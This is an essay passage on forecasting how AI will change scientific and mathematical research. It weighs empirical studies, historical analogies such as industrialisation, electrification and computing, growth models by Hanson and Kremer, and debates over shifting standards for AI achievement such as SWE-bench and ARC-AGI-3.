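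Scientists who use AI publish 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who don't and receive 4.84 times as many citations. Some of that gap may arise because scientists who publish more have more chances to use AI. If every paper had the same 0.75 percent chance of using AI, a scientist with a hundred papers would have a 53 percent chance of at least one AI paper, and a scientist with five would have a 4 percent chance. Prolific scientists would then be more likely to be counted as AI users even if AI did nothing for them. The advantage persists when Hao and colleagues compare people with similar early careers, but they say they can't fully establish cause and effect.

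Their best-known result is that AI narrows science. They represented each paper as a point in a space where papers on similar topics lie close together, and found that batches of AI papers span 4.63 percent less of that space than batches of other papers. Papers that cite the same AI paper cite one another 22 percent less often than usual, as if many people were working on the same topic without reading each other's work. AI papers are concentrated on topics with plentiful data, which may explain both findings.

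The study compares AI papers with other papers, not science before AI with science after it. AI papers make up under 1 percent of the total, so they can hardly have narrowed the range of science as a whole by much. The figures also come mostly from older forms of machine learning, and the study excludes mathematics and computer science.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) seems to find the opposite, since papers that use AI score higher on measures of novelty as well as citations. Both results could be true, because if a thousand biologists each apply a new method to the same large dataset, each paper may be novel even though together they cover a narrow range of topics.

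AI teams were also smaller, averaging 1.99 junior scientists compared with 2.89 in other teams. Juniors who used AI became project leaders sooner, after 7.33 years instead of 8.70. So a forecaster could cite the same paper as evidence either that AI helps young scientists or that it leaves room for fewer of them.

In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the truth of a study that had seemed to settle how AI affects research in a company, and asked for the paper's withdrawal. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, had released the paper in November 2024. He reported that an AI tool given to 1,018 scientists in the materials laboratory of a large, unnamed American firm had raised the discovery of new materials by 44 percent and patent filings by 39 percent. He also reported that the best scientists gained most and that 82 percent of scientists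 became less satisfied with their work. Before MIT's announcement, eminent economists had praised the paper, and newspapers and policy reports had repeated its numbers.

Nobody should use the materials figures now, but it still matters why people believed them. They were precise, they answered a question many people were asking, and no second study existed to contradict them. The AlphaFold literature looks messier but is more trustworthy, because four groups of researchers have studied much the same archive and disagree. The evidence on Go, like the materials evidence, comes from one group, but Shin and colleagues have published their data and code, so others can check it.

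### Comparing the outcomes

| Field | Forecast | Effect on people | Effect on the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Computer champion by 1967; it came in 1997 | Professionals still play; far more amateurs play online | Players prepare with programs; human partners no longer add much |
| Go | A hundred years or more; it took 19 | A leading champion retired; professional play continues | Better moves and earlier departures from known openings |
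| Radiology | AI better than radiologists by 2021, or perhaps 2026 | More staff and training places | AI takes over some image reading; doctors still sign the reports |
| Language processing | Few expected ChatGPT | Distress among students, then more money and attention | Whole lines of research ended; many now study language models |
| Protein structure | AlphaFold2 would "change everything" | Experimenters carry on; predictors lost their main problem | Predictions serve as starting points; more study of neglected proteins |

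The experts' occupation has survived in all five fields, but for different reasons. Chess and Go professionals have spectators, who want to watch people compete even though a phone could beat both players. Noahpinion's *The end of the age of heroes* describes a great-uncle who could multiply large numbers in his head. Employers once paid people like him for their answers, but stopped when machines could provide them more cheaply. Radiologists also sell answers, but demand for theirs is growing and someone has to be liable for mistakes. Researchers in language processing had neither protection. They lost many of their research questions but kept their jobs by finding new questions, at a time when companies wanted to hire them.

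The earlier field that mathematics most resembles depends on the effect being forecast. For the number of results, it is protein structure prediction, where AI produced predicted structures in enormous numbers after specialists had struggled to determine structures one at a time. Experimenters have kept up a steady output, but this gives mathematicians limited reassurance, because there are still good reasons to determine a structure experimentally after it has been predicted. Once a proof has been machine-checked, there is no comparable reason to prove the theorem again, although people may want a shorter or clearer proof.

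Mathematics is most like language processing in how AI affects the training of researchers. In both fields, AI can now solve problems that used to be enough for a thesis, and students have to choose a topic without knowing whether it will still be viable when they graduate. Funding may differ. Companies spent heavily on language research because they could sell language models, but it isn't obvious that they will pay university mathematicians for theorems that their own agents can prove.

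It is harder to say which of these fields employment in mathematics will resemble. Universities pay most mathematicians to teach as well as to do research, so, like radiologists, they have duties that AI's most impressive skill doesn't cover. But an ageing population doesn't increase demand for theorems as it does for medical scans, and no law requires a mathematician to sign a proof. If mathematicians keep their jobs, it will probably be because they teach rather than because of demand for their results.

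Go is the most hopeful case for human understanding. Professionals became better players by studying a program that couldn't explain its moves, and they improved even in positions where they had no moves to copy. Mathematicians could learn from AI proofs in the same way, though they would get slower feedback than Go players, who may lose a game the same day they misunderstand an idea.

These five fields may be a biased sample, since they are famous either because AI beat the experts or because a well-known forecast failed. Chess and Go are both board games, so they hardly count as two independent cases. The list also leaves out workers who got less attention, such as freelancers. Xiang Hui and colleagues found that within months of ChatGPT's release, freelancers in the most exposed occupations, such as writing, had about 2 percent fewer jobs and 5 percent lower earnings on a large online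 marketplace.

The list is weak evidence for a forecast, as Laplace's rule shows. With no occupation lost in five cases, the rule gives a chance of 1/7, or 14 percent, that the next one will disappear over a similar period. Counting chess and Go as one case raises this to 1/6. Human calculators did lose their occupation, and there was no principled reason to leave them off the list. Adding them as a sixth case would nearly double the original estimate, to 2/8, or 25 percent.

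## Industrialisation, electricity and the computer as models for AI

AI has so far changed only a few fields, and most of those changes stayed within one profession. People who expect it to change nearly everything therefore often compare it with a technology that did, usually the machinery of the industrial revolution, electric power or the computer. These comparisons lead to very different forecasts. Someone who extrapolates from industrialisation may expect the world economy to double every few weeks, while someone who has studied electricity will expect to wait decades for the main benefits. Someone who remembers how mathematicians adopted the computer will expect them to give AI the tedious parts of their work and continue with the rest.

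### Hanson's growth modes

The boldest of these forecasts comes from Robin Hanson, the economist who debated Yudkowsky in 2008. Ten years earlier, Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, had begun to model the world's total output over two million years. Nobody measured output for most of that time, so he relied on estimates that economists had derived from the size of the population. He proposed that output had grown in a few "modes", each with its own constant doubling time. In May 2000 his preferred version had three economic modes, and he added the growth of animal brains as the mode that came before them:

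| What grew | Doubling time | Speed relative to the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | |
| Hunting economy | 224,000 years | 152 times faster |
| Farming economy | 909 years | 246 times faster |
| Industrial economy | 6.3 years | 144 times faster |

Hanson projected the next mode by assuming that it would outpace industry by about as much as one of the earlier modes outpaced its predecessor. Industry's doubling time of 6.3 years is about 329 weeks. Dividing by 144 gives a new one of 2.3 weeks, dividing by 246 gives 1.3 weeks, and the remaining ratio gives a figure in between. If such a mode first became noticeable in 2041, by 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

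Hanson called this a "remarkably precise estimate", but the precision depends on how he joined the modes together. If x and y are the outputs of two neighbouring modes, his preferred formula for the whole economy is

(xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

where a large value of a makes the economy switch abruptly from the old mode to the new one, and a value near 0 makes it switch gradually. The best fit had an abrupt switch to farming (a = 2.4) and a very gradual one to industry (a = 0.094). He also tried a = 1, which simply adds the modes up. That version needs four economic modes and fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent instead of 1.7. But it puts the next doubling time anywhere between 0.05 and 4 years. In an online post of June 1998, Hanson (1998), in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, had given a range of one month to four years. In the last version of the paper, Hanson (2000) wrote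 that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days.

The date is even less certain. In the preferred version, the industrial mode would have ended in 1976 or 1996, before Hanson wrote, if it had lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming did. Counting the doublings differently moves the end to 2067 or later.

The method did reasonably well in a test on older data. Using only figures up to 1900, the simple sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and the preferred formula predicted 22-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold. But the test only involved predicting growth within a mode that had already begun, which is much easier than predicting a new mode.

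We can add a rough test of our own. In the preferred formula, the growth rate when industry overtakes farming is the average of the two modes' rates. Hanson dated that moment to 2020, so the economy should by then have been doubling about every 12.5 years. According to Open Philanthropy, it took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019. If we use 19 years as industry's doubling time throughout, the next mode's doubling time is between 4 and 21 weeks. That is still extremely fast, so the exact speed of the industrial mode isn't the main problem.

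The main problem is that the forecast rests on two economic transitions and one in the size of animals' brains. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* says there is no very strong reason to think that growth modes follow any particular pattern, but that Hanson's projection is a reasonable best guess if they do. The pattern also does not identify the cause of the next mode. Hanson mentions computers that replace most human labour as a candidate, but his data could not show whether an AI that proves theorems begins a new mode or is just another useful product of the old one.

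Hanson suggests that a new mode should exist on a small scale, already growing at its own speed, before it is big enough to affect the whole economy. The number of scientific journals, for example, has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. By this test, a forecaster who expects the economy to double every two weeks should be able to point to something that already doubles that fast and could plausibly continue. Hanson's own example was computer hardware, which had been doubling every one to two years.

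### Kremer's single curve

The economist Michael Kremer had already explained much the same history without any separate modes. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, starts from the idea that everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, and that one invention can serve any number of people. Technology therefore improves at a rate proportional to the population. For most of history, better technology also meant more people rather than richer ones, so population grew in step with technology. Together these assumptions give

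dp/dt = kp²

where p is the population and k is a constant. When the population doubles, its growth rate doubles too, so the next doubling takes half as long. Farming and industry become two stretches of one accelerating curve.

The population figures fit this fairly well until recently. By Kremer's estimates, the population grew by less than 0.00073 percent a year before 10,000 BC, by 0.037 percent a year from then to the year 1, and by 0.073 percent a year from then to 1600. He also found a natural experiment in the rising seas at the end of the last ice age, which cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the Old World and from one another. If larger populations invent more, the four regions' level of technology should have ranked in order of population size when Europeans arrived around 1500. It did, and the probability of that order arising by chance is 1 in 24. But four regions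 are a small sample, and they differed in crops, animals and climate as well as in size.

A curve of this kind reaches infinity on a definite date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to the world's population and published it in *Science* as "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". That Friday came a week before Alpöge's announcement, and the world's population was about eight billion. Population growth had peaked in the 1960s. Kremer's explanation is that people have fewer children once they become rich enough. Output growth has slowed as well. In *Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post that lists successive doublings of the world economy, the doubling time falls from 1,000 years to 15 by 1975 and then rises to 20 and more.

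Kremer's curve and Hanson's steps imply different amounts of warning before AI transforms growth. On Kremer's account, growth stopped accelerating because the number of potential inventors stopped accelerating. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that this might change if machine intelligence could substitute for human labour. Growth should then rise to 4 percent a year, then 6, then 10, which would give forecasters some time to notice. On Hanson's account, they would have very little warning. In his example, the new mode of growth adds less than 0.4 percent to the usual growth rate one year and 6 percent the next, and the world is unrecognisable six years after that.

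The historical data don't clearly favour either account. Hanson's sum of modes has a much smaller average error than the best single curve (1.8 percent compared with 10 percent), but it also has many more adjustable parameters. Kremer found no break at the industrial revolution in his full sample, but could find one if he left out the figures after 1960. A modeller of long-run growth, commenting on Ben Garfinkel's forum post *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, admitted the data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may offer no more insight than verbal argument.

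### Electricity and the long wait

The case for patience with AI draws on the electrification of factories. By the late 1980s, economists were puzzled that computers had spread so widely with so little effect on productivity. The economic historian Paul David argued in *The Dynamo and the Computer* that electricity had once had just as little effect.

Electric motors first drove machinery in a factory in about 1884. According to Devine (1983), steam engines still provided around 80 percent of the power for driving machinery at the turn of the century, and electric motors reached 78 percent only in 1929. Productivity gains also came late. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) reports that American manufacturing output, relative to the labour and capital that went into it, grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than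 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929.

The delay was partly due to existing factories. David, quoted in Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, explains that it was unprofitable to replace plants built for water and steam that still worked. In those plants, one big engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Many owners at first just used electric motors to turn the shafts. They gained far more when they gave each machine its own motor, which let them put up light, single-storey buildings, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and stop one section without stopping the rest.

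Electricity also became much cheaper after about 1914, as large regional power stations replaced small local ones. Mass immigration from Europe ended, and by the early 1920s industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher relative to prices than a decade before, which gave employers a strong reason to reorganise. David and Wright argue that the surge of the 1920s needed all of these changes at once. A forecaster in 1890 could hardly have predicted later American immigration law, even with a perfect understanding of the electric motor.

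David's comparison held up for a while. American productivity growth rose in the mid-1990s, a few years after his paper, but it fell back about ten years later.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply the same lesson to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as "normal", so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They expect AI to transform the economy, but "on the timescale of decades". In slides based on the essay, Narayanan treats the invention of a method, the products that use it and the diffusion of those products as separate stages. A language model is an invention, and tests of the model measure only this first stage. An AI code editor is a product, and its diffusion begins when people adopt it and continues as they change how they work.

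People have adopted AI faster than businesses adopted the computer. David (1990) cites an estimate that only 10 percent of the world's 50 million businesses were using computers almost forty years after the first commercial machines. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that nearly 40 percent of American adults under 65 had used generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that most used it so seldom that it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours. Use has grown since, but the number of users is still a poor guide to how much they have reorganised their work. A laboratory can use AI only to write up the same experiments faster, just as a factory could use an electric motor only to turn its old shafts.

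Whether AI takes decades to change a science probably depends on whether that science has anything like the old factories. Pure mathematics has very little like them, so a mathematician can start using a new model the day it comes out. Only sixteen months separated the olympiad gold medal from the Riemann proof. Electricity is therefore a bad guide to how fast results arrive in mathematics, though it may be a better guide to how fast departments change their courses and hiring. Biology has laboratories, safety rules and clinical trials, all designed for the speed at which people come up with hypotheses, so a wait of decades is easier to believe there.

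The record outside the United States also suggests that latecomers can move faster than pioneers. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of that decade its factories used electric power about as much as American ones. In Japan, many small weaving workshops went straight from hand looms to looms with electric motors, and by 1930 the change to electric power was more complete there than in the United States. If sciences are like countries, physicists could benefit from methods that mathematicians have already worked out.

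But the countries didn't all gain equally. In the 1920s, manufacturing productivity rose by 5.3 percent a year in the United States and 4.3 percent in Japan. In Britain it rose by only 1.9 percent a year between 1924 and 1937. David and Wright suggest that American firms had more experience of paying high wages and that American schools produced workers who were easier to train. One country's gain was therefore a poor estimate of another's, even with the same motors in the same kinds of factory.

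### The computer in mathematics

Mathematics has its own precedent, since mathematicians have been handing over work to machines for about eighty years. Before that, a "computer" was a person employed to do calculations. In the 1790s Gaspard de Prony divided the work of calculating enormous French mathematical tables into three levels. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, a second group turned them into instructions, and dozens of others followed the instructions, which required only addition and subtraction. In New York, the Mathematical Tables Project employed up to about 450 people on similar work from 1938. Electronic machines then took over, and the job disappeared.

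Computers later took on algebra as well. The astronomer Charles-Eugène Delaunay spent twenty years deriving and checking a formula for the position of the Moon, which he published in two volumes in the 1860s. In 1970 three researchers had a computer repeat the derivation, which took about twenty hours and revealed only a few mistakes in Delaunay's work. Programs that manipulate symbols are now common enough that students use them for homework.

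In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved the four-colour theorem with the help of a computer. The theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Their proof showed that every map must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries, and that none of these could appear in a smallest counterexample. Appel and Haken devised the strategy, and the computer spent more than a thousand hours checking the arrangements. Some mathematicians were unhappy with a proof that nobody could check by hand, but mathematicians did not lose their jobs to the computer.

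Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician at the University of Wisconsin, drew a general lesson from this history in his 2014 book *How Not to Be Wrong*. In a passage that Understanding AI quotes, he says that much of what once counted as research is now no more admirable than adding up a column of figures. When a machine can do something, mathematicians reclassify it as computation and move on to something else, "like action heroes outracing a fireball". He expected them to do the same if machines took over much of what they now call research. (He made an exception for machines that completely surpass human minds and end civilisation.)

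In July, Yu Deng forecast that AI would handle the technical details, which is a newer version of the same idea. He said that as AI gets stronger, "we'll redefine what are technical details".

A serious objection to both versions is that AI now searches for proofs, which many mathematicians would have called their real work. Calculators, algebra programs and Appel and Haken's computer all left that search to people. A partial precedent came in 1996, when a program by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory found a proof of the Robbins conjecture, which had been open since the 1930s. But McCune's program worked only on problems that people could state as short equations, so most mathematicians could ignore it, unlike a system that produces proofs in number theory, geometry and fluid dynamics.

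Deng's forecast therefore requires some valuable work, other than proving theorems, that AI won't soon learn to do. Choosing problems and inventing concepts are the obvious candidates, but Jacob Tsimerman, the Fields medallist bound for OpenAI, doubts that they will stay beyond AI's abilities. He told Understanding AI that people had said AI would never do mathematics even though it could speak, and then that it would never do research even though it could win contests. Deng is extrapolating from people always having found new work, and Tsimerman from AI always having gone on to do what people said it couldn't. These patterns have been compatible so far because mathematicians could still find new work as AI improved. They will conflict only if AI learns to do all the valuable work that remains.

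Ellenberg's record also leaves out the hundreds of people who calculated tables. Mathematicians survived the electronic computer, but these people lost their jobs. They did part of the work of mathematics, and it looks as if nobody lost out only because we don't count them as mathematicians. If AI takes over proofs, people in 2060 may say just as truthfully that no "real" mathematician lost a job, because by then they no longer count proving theorems as the work of real mathematicians.

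### Objections to such comparisons

These models give largely different forecasts for theoretical physics in 2036. Hanson's steps imply that the field will hardly differ from today unless the next growth mode has begun, in which case it will be unrecognisable. The history of electricity suggests that physicists will be using AI everywhere but won't yet have reorganised their work to make the most of it. The history of computers in mathematics suggests that they will be working on problems nobody now thinks of as physics.

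Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, complained in 2024 that arguments about the risks of AI rely too heavily on analogies. He argued that people tend to choose an analogy that fits what they already believe. He accepted analogies as illustrations, but wanted people to argue from evidence about AI systems themselves. Forecasts of AI's effect on research have the same problem, since an investor in AI is likely to think of the industrial revolution and a mathematics professor of the pocket calculator.

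Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, object to fitting curves to long stretches of history at all. They argue that disputes about whether AI will transform society depend largely on beliefs about how history works, which technical knowledge can't settle. Their examples count against both enthusiasts and sceptics. In the early 1900s the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal output and concluded that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. A century later Theodore Modis, a critic of such predictions, fitted a levelling-off curve to the number of internet users and expected it to stabilise at around 72 percent. In the United States it is now about 92 percent. Both men assumed the shape of the curve in advance, and that assumption determined most of the forecast.

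These objections are good reasons to distrust any single comparison, but forecasters still need comparisons. Someone who dismisses all this history and predicts that physics will change little by 2036 is comparing the next ten years with the last ten. Cold Takes discusses a similar case. Economic growth has been steady for only a couple of centuries and has sped up over the past ten thousand years, yet some people demand very strong evidence for a growth explosion because they think growth has always been steady. Even Barnett's evidence about AI systems comes from existing ones, and using it means assuming that later systems will resemble them in some respect. It is better to state the comparison so that other people can dispute it.

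Forecasters can also use more cases. In a survey completed in 2020, AI Impacts examined 37 technological trends for sudden jumps. It measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate, and found ten events that clearly exceeded a century. They include the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, the first nuclear weapons and a material discovered in 1987 that superconducts at unusually high temperatures. Such jumps happen, but most technologies improve without them. The survey probably makes them look more common than they are, because the researchers looked for trends in which people had suspected a jump.

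By the same measure, the 372 families of results in OpenAI's October release represent roughly sixteen years of progress in mathematics. This estimate uses the rate of about 24 solutions a year implied by the older record of conjectures, and it assumes that the two sets of problems are comparable. Sixteen years is a large jump for one day, but much smaller than the ten jumps in the survey.

A century's worth of progress on one measure can arrive at once without changing much else. The George Washington Bridge, another of the ten events, opened in 1931 with a span almost twice as long as any before it. Bridge builders learned a great deal from it, but its main effect for most people in New York was a quicker trip to New Jersey.

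## Moving the goalposts: when a changed standard is justified

Forecasters can learn from past cases only if they agree on which ones were successes, but people often change their minds afterwards about what counts as a success in AI. In Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, the writer asks a friend when AI will achieve humanlike intelligence. The friend replies that it already has, because most people in 1995 would have said so if they had seen today's models, and that the goalposts shift each time AI improves.

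*Moving the goalposts* means changing the standard for a significant result after somebody has met the old one. The phrase is usually an accusation of bad faith, but the change can be justified. Suppose a father promises his daughter a later bedtime once she can read a whole book aloud, and she does it that evening. If he realises she knew the book by heart and hands her another, he is *repairing a broken test*. If he lets her stay up but wonders whether she understood the story, he is *asking a different question*. If he says that only chapter books count, because he has already decided she is too young to stay up, he is *retreating to protect a belief*. The girl may find these hard to tell apart, since in each case she meets one standard and then hears about another.

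### The AI effect

Long before language models existed, people complained that once a program can do something, we stop regarding it as a sign of intelligence. They call this the *AI effect*. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, called it an odd paradox in *Machines Who Think*, because other disciplines absorbed each success and left AI researchers with only the problems they hadn't solved.

The best-known version, "Artificial intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet", is a misquotation of the computer scientist Larry Tesler. Tesler writes in his online *CV* that his actual words, from about 1970, were "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". He was describing people who define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence. Such people have to deny intelligence to animals as well as machines.

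Chess is the usual example. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter predicted that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence and not be exclusively a chess player. In 1996, after Deep Blue had won a game against Kasparov, he told The New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He moved the goalposts by the definition above, but he did so openly and with good evidence that his old standard was wrong, since Deep Blue was a strong machine that could only play chess, which he had said wouldn't happen.

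### Three tests

Three questions help to separate a retreat from a repair or a new question:

- Did anyone state the new standard before the result?
- Did this speaker accept the old standard?
- Does the revised view risk a new prediction?

We need to check whether each individual speaker accepted the old standard. Suppose that in 2024 one mathematician says AI will never win a contest and another says contests prove nothing. After AI wins one, the first goes quiet and we hear only the second. Mathematicians as a group now seem to have moved the goalposts, although neither of the two has changed their standard.

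The dates can also mislead, because people sometimes don't know what they value until they see something that lacks it. *Summits and Goalposts* (2026), a blog essay, describes a graduate seminar on AI companions in which one student had formed close friendships with people online, entirely through text. Through the discussion, the student noticed an unspoken assumption in those friendships, that the friends would meet if one travelled near the other, which an AI can't do. The student hadn't stated this standard before, but it wasn't an excuse made up to rule out AI.

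The question about new predictions comes from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. He thought that every theory constantly faces contrary evidence, so scientists can't abandon one at its first failure. Instead, they protect its core by revising the assumptions around it. Lakatos called a research programme *progressive* if its revisions predict unexpected facts, at least some of which turn out to be true. He called it *degenerating* if they only accommodate facts already known. An LSE summary of his 1973 talk gives the return of Halley's comet as an example of a successful prediction.

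*Summits and Goalposts* applies this distinction to AI, using two cases from astronomy. Ptolemaic astronomers kept the Earth at the centre of the universe by adding extra circles to the planets' paths, which explained old observations but predicted nothing new. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory gave it, astronomers kept the theory, proposed an unseen planet and calculated where it should be. Johann Galle looked there and found Neptune. (Astronomers then tried the same thing with Mercury, and nobody ever found the planet they proposed. The revision was respectable but wrong.)

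By this standard, someone who says that a result doesn't show real understanding should also say what AI will still get wrong. Lakatos set no deadline. A degenerating programme can recover, so its defenders can always ask for more time, as Paul Feyerabend pointed out. A forecaster can avoid this problem by giving a date for the prediction.

The psychologist Steven Pinker defended changing tests along similar lines in 2022. Critics of GPT-3 had collected its blunders, and others expected each new model to avoid the blunders of the last. Pinker replied that it makes no sense for scientists to commit to one benchmark for an empirical question forever, since they need more sensitive tests as they learn more. He also distinguished the question of how to build a useful AI from whether people think the way GPT-3 does. He estimated that GPT-3 had trained on the equivalent of 10,000 years of continuous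 speech, while children get pretty good at language after three years.

That is a fair example of asking a different question, because the difference in training remains even if later models give better answers. But Pinker also doubted that larger models would avoid the old blunders, and said that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write legal briefs because it had no way to represent intentions. People now use its successors for both. Pinker deserves credit for making claims that could turn out false, but since they did, his explanation is somewhat less credible.

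### From contests to research to new theories

In mathematics, the standard has moved from contest problems to research problems, and now to building new theories. Many mathematicians accepted that AI had met the research standard when OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026) quotes the Fields medallist Tim Gowers, who had no doubt that the disproof was a milestone in AI mathematics. Daniel Litt called it the first autonomous AI result he found exciting in itself.

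Others emphasized what AI had not done. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* says the model cleverly applied existing ideas from several subfields but pioneered no genuinely new techniques. In August, Schneier wrote in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* that no AI had yet developed a substantial new conceptual framework to solve a problem. The Algorithmic Bridge reports that even Noam Brown, who works at OpenAI, said Astra wasn't building new branches of mathematics.

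Mathematicians didn't invent this distinction in response to AI. Gowers wrote an essay in 2000 about two cultures in mathematics, one devoted to solving problems and the other to building theories. He defended the problem-solvers, who he thought got too little respect. Schneier also wrote before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs, so he can't have chosen his standard to exclude them.

Theory-building is weak as a standard because hardly anyone says what would satisfy it. Enthusiasts can call an AI's new definition a framework while sceptics call it a convenience. A more useful test might be whether, by 2030, mathematicians outside the AI companies are using concepts first introduced by an AI to solve problems the AI wasn't working on. If they are, someone who still denies that AI can build theories will probably be retreating.

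Another objection to the Riemann proof is that it explains nothing. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta Magazine, in remarks that Romero repeats, that mathematics is really about the question "why?", which the proof doesn't answer at all. This standard, too, predates the models. In 1994 the Fields medallist William Thurston argued that a mathematician's job is to advance human understanding of mathematics. He thought people disliked the computer proof of the four-colour theorem because they wanted to understand it, not because they doubted it.

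But professions don't always reward what they say they value. Hiring committees and prize juries have rewarded people for proving theorems, including theorems that few others understood. Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* openly proposes giving less weight to the volume of results and more to judging which questions and answers matter. This raises a new question about what to reward people for, without denying anything AI has done.

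The computer scientist Cal Newport judged the unit distance result by commercial value. In an email that Marcus published in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, he called AI's role in mathematics important. But he argued that if the model were brilliant more generally, OpenAI would have shown it earning or saving companies a great deal of money. He thought its best results were limited to areas that suit language models, such as mathematics and coding. Newport offered this standard after the result, but it does imply a testable prediction. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on Raju's unpublished physics problems counts somewhat against that prediction, though those problems are also calculations.

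### Blumberg and the Jacobian conjecture

Andrew Blumberg, a mathematician at Columbia and a member of the team behind First Proof, was unimpressed by Claude's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. He told Mashable, in comments that appear in The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*, that it hadn't changed his view of what AI can and can't do, and was "exactly the kind of thing I would expect AI to be able to do". He thinks it shows only that there are a lot of polynomials, which are hard for people to check but not for machines.

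His earlier statements suggest that this is not a retreat, although it sounds like one. In Columbia News' *Could AI Supplant a Mathematician?* (2026), published five months before the counterexample, he said that the best papers introduce ideas that no one has had before. He also called it irresponsible to say that machines could never do this, and expected their abilities to change quickly. He did not treat the Jacobian conjecture, or any other famous problem, as the standard in that interview.

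His claim to have expected such a result is harder to support. In the team's own trial, models had completely solved two of the ten First Proof problems, and he explained that both were close to problems already solved in the literature. That explanation wouldn't have led many people to expect a counterexample that mathematicians had missed for 87 years.

The remark about polynomials is also too dismissive. Computers have manipulated polynomials for more than half a century, so if any machine could easily have done the search, somebody would probably have found the counterexample long ago. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* shows that the counterexample has a neat structure, which starts from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A cubic with three different linear factors can be split this way in three ways, depending on which factor is taken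 out. Different inputs therefore give the same output, as a counterexample requires. The rest of the argument reduces the map to three dimensions.

This structure doesn't show how Claude found the map, but it makes blind checking a poor description of the result. Many outside researchers called the result a milestone, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. Blumberg was entitled to keep requiring new ideas, but he probably should have updated his view a little.

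Enthusiasts also claim to be unmoved. Zvi felt "only a small lurch" at the Riemann proof and mostly didn't update, because earlier advances in mathematics had already changed his mind. Anyone can say afterwards that they weren't surprised, which is one reason for forecasters to put their bets in writing beforehand.

### Two benchmarks and the word "AGI"

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. A model has to fix a reported fault, and automatic tests check the fix. OpenAI published this version in 2024, after people had screened an older set for bad problems. In February 2026 it audited 138 problems that models often failed. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that at least 59.4 percent of these had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or one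 in six of the whole set. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer useful as a measure of coding ability.

This change was mostly a repair. The evidence concerned the test itself, and the two faults pushed scores in opposite directions, since memorised problems raise them and flawed tests lower them. But OpenAI chose to audit problems that models often failed, which is where tests that wrongly reject answers will turn up. A fairer audit would also sample problems that models pass, to find tests that wrongly accept answers.

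The ARC-AGI tests are puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI, and their designers have replaced them twice. Models scored around 5 percent on the first version when François Chollet introduced it in 2019, and OpenAI's o3 reached about 80 percent in late 2024. Leading models took about a year to do well on the second version. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, tests whether a player can explore an unfamiliar environment, set goals and plan, and the best models initially scored below 1 percent. *Summits and Goalposts* considers the series progressive because the designers state in advance which further ability each version is meant to measure.

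Chollet had given a stopping condition in December 2024, when he announced o3's result. He said that we would know AGI had arrived when it became impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This condition counters the objection that a low first score means little because designers who look for tasks that current models fail will always find some.

GPT-6 Astra received two scores on the same day in September for ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that a model plays through a harness. The harness is software that passes information to the model and helps it keep track of what has happened. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 percent with one that uses memory features designed by OpenAI. OpenAI wrote that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3".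 The foundation treats 62.7 percent as the like-for-like figure and said it was not claiming Astra is AGI.

The standard harness score is better for comparing models from different companies, but someone who wants to know what OpenAI's whole system can do has good reason to prefer the system's score. OpenAI's claim of saturation is true only of the system. On either score, anyone who cited models' near-zero results in the spring as evidence that they can't explore now has to drop that argument. The foundation's caution about AGI follows from a condition Chollet stated almost two years earlier.

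People who argue about whether Astra is AGI often define AGI differently. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* points out that even if AGI means matching humans at most tasks, we can still debate which tasks count and which humans set the standard. Helen Toner, quoted in *Summits and Goalposts*, thinks today's best systems meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others'. Davidson's definition covers virtually any cognitive task at no more than human cost, so a score on puzzle games can't settle whether Astra meets it.

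### Standards that enthusiasts loosened

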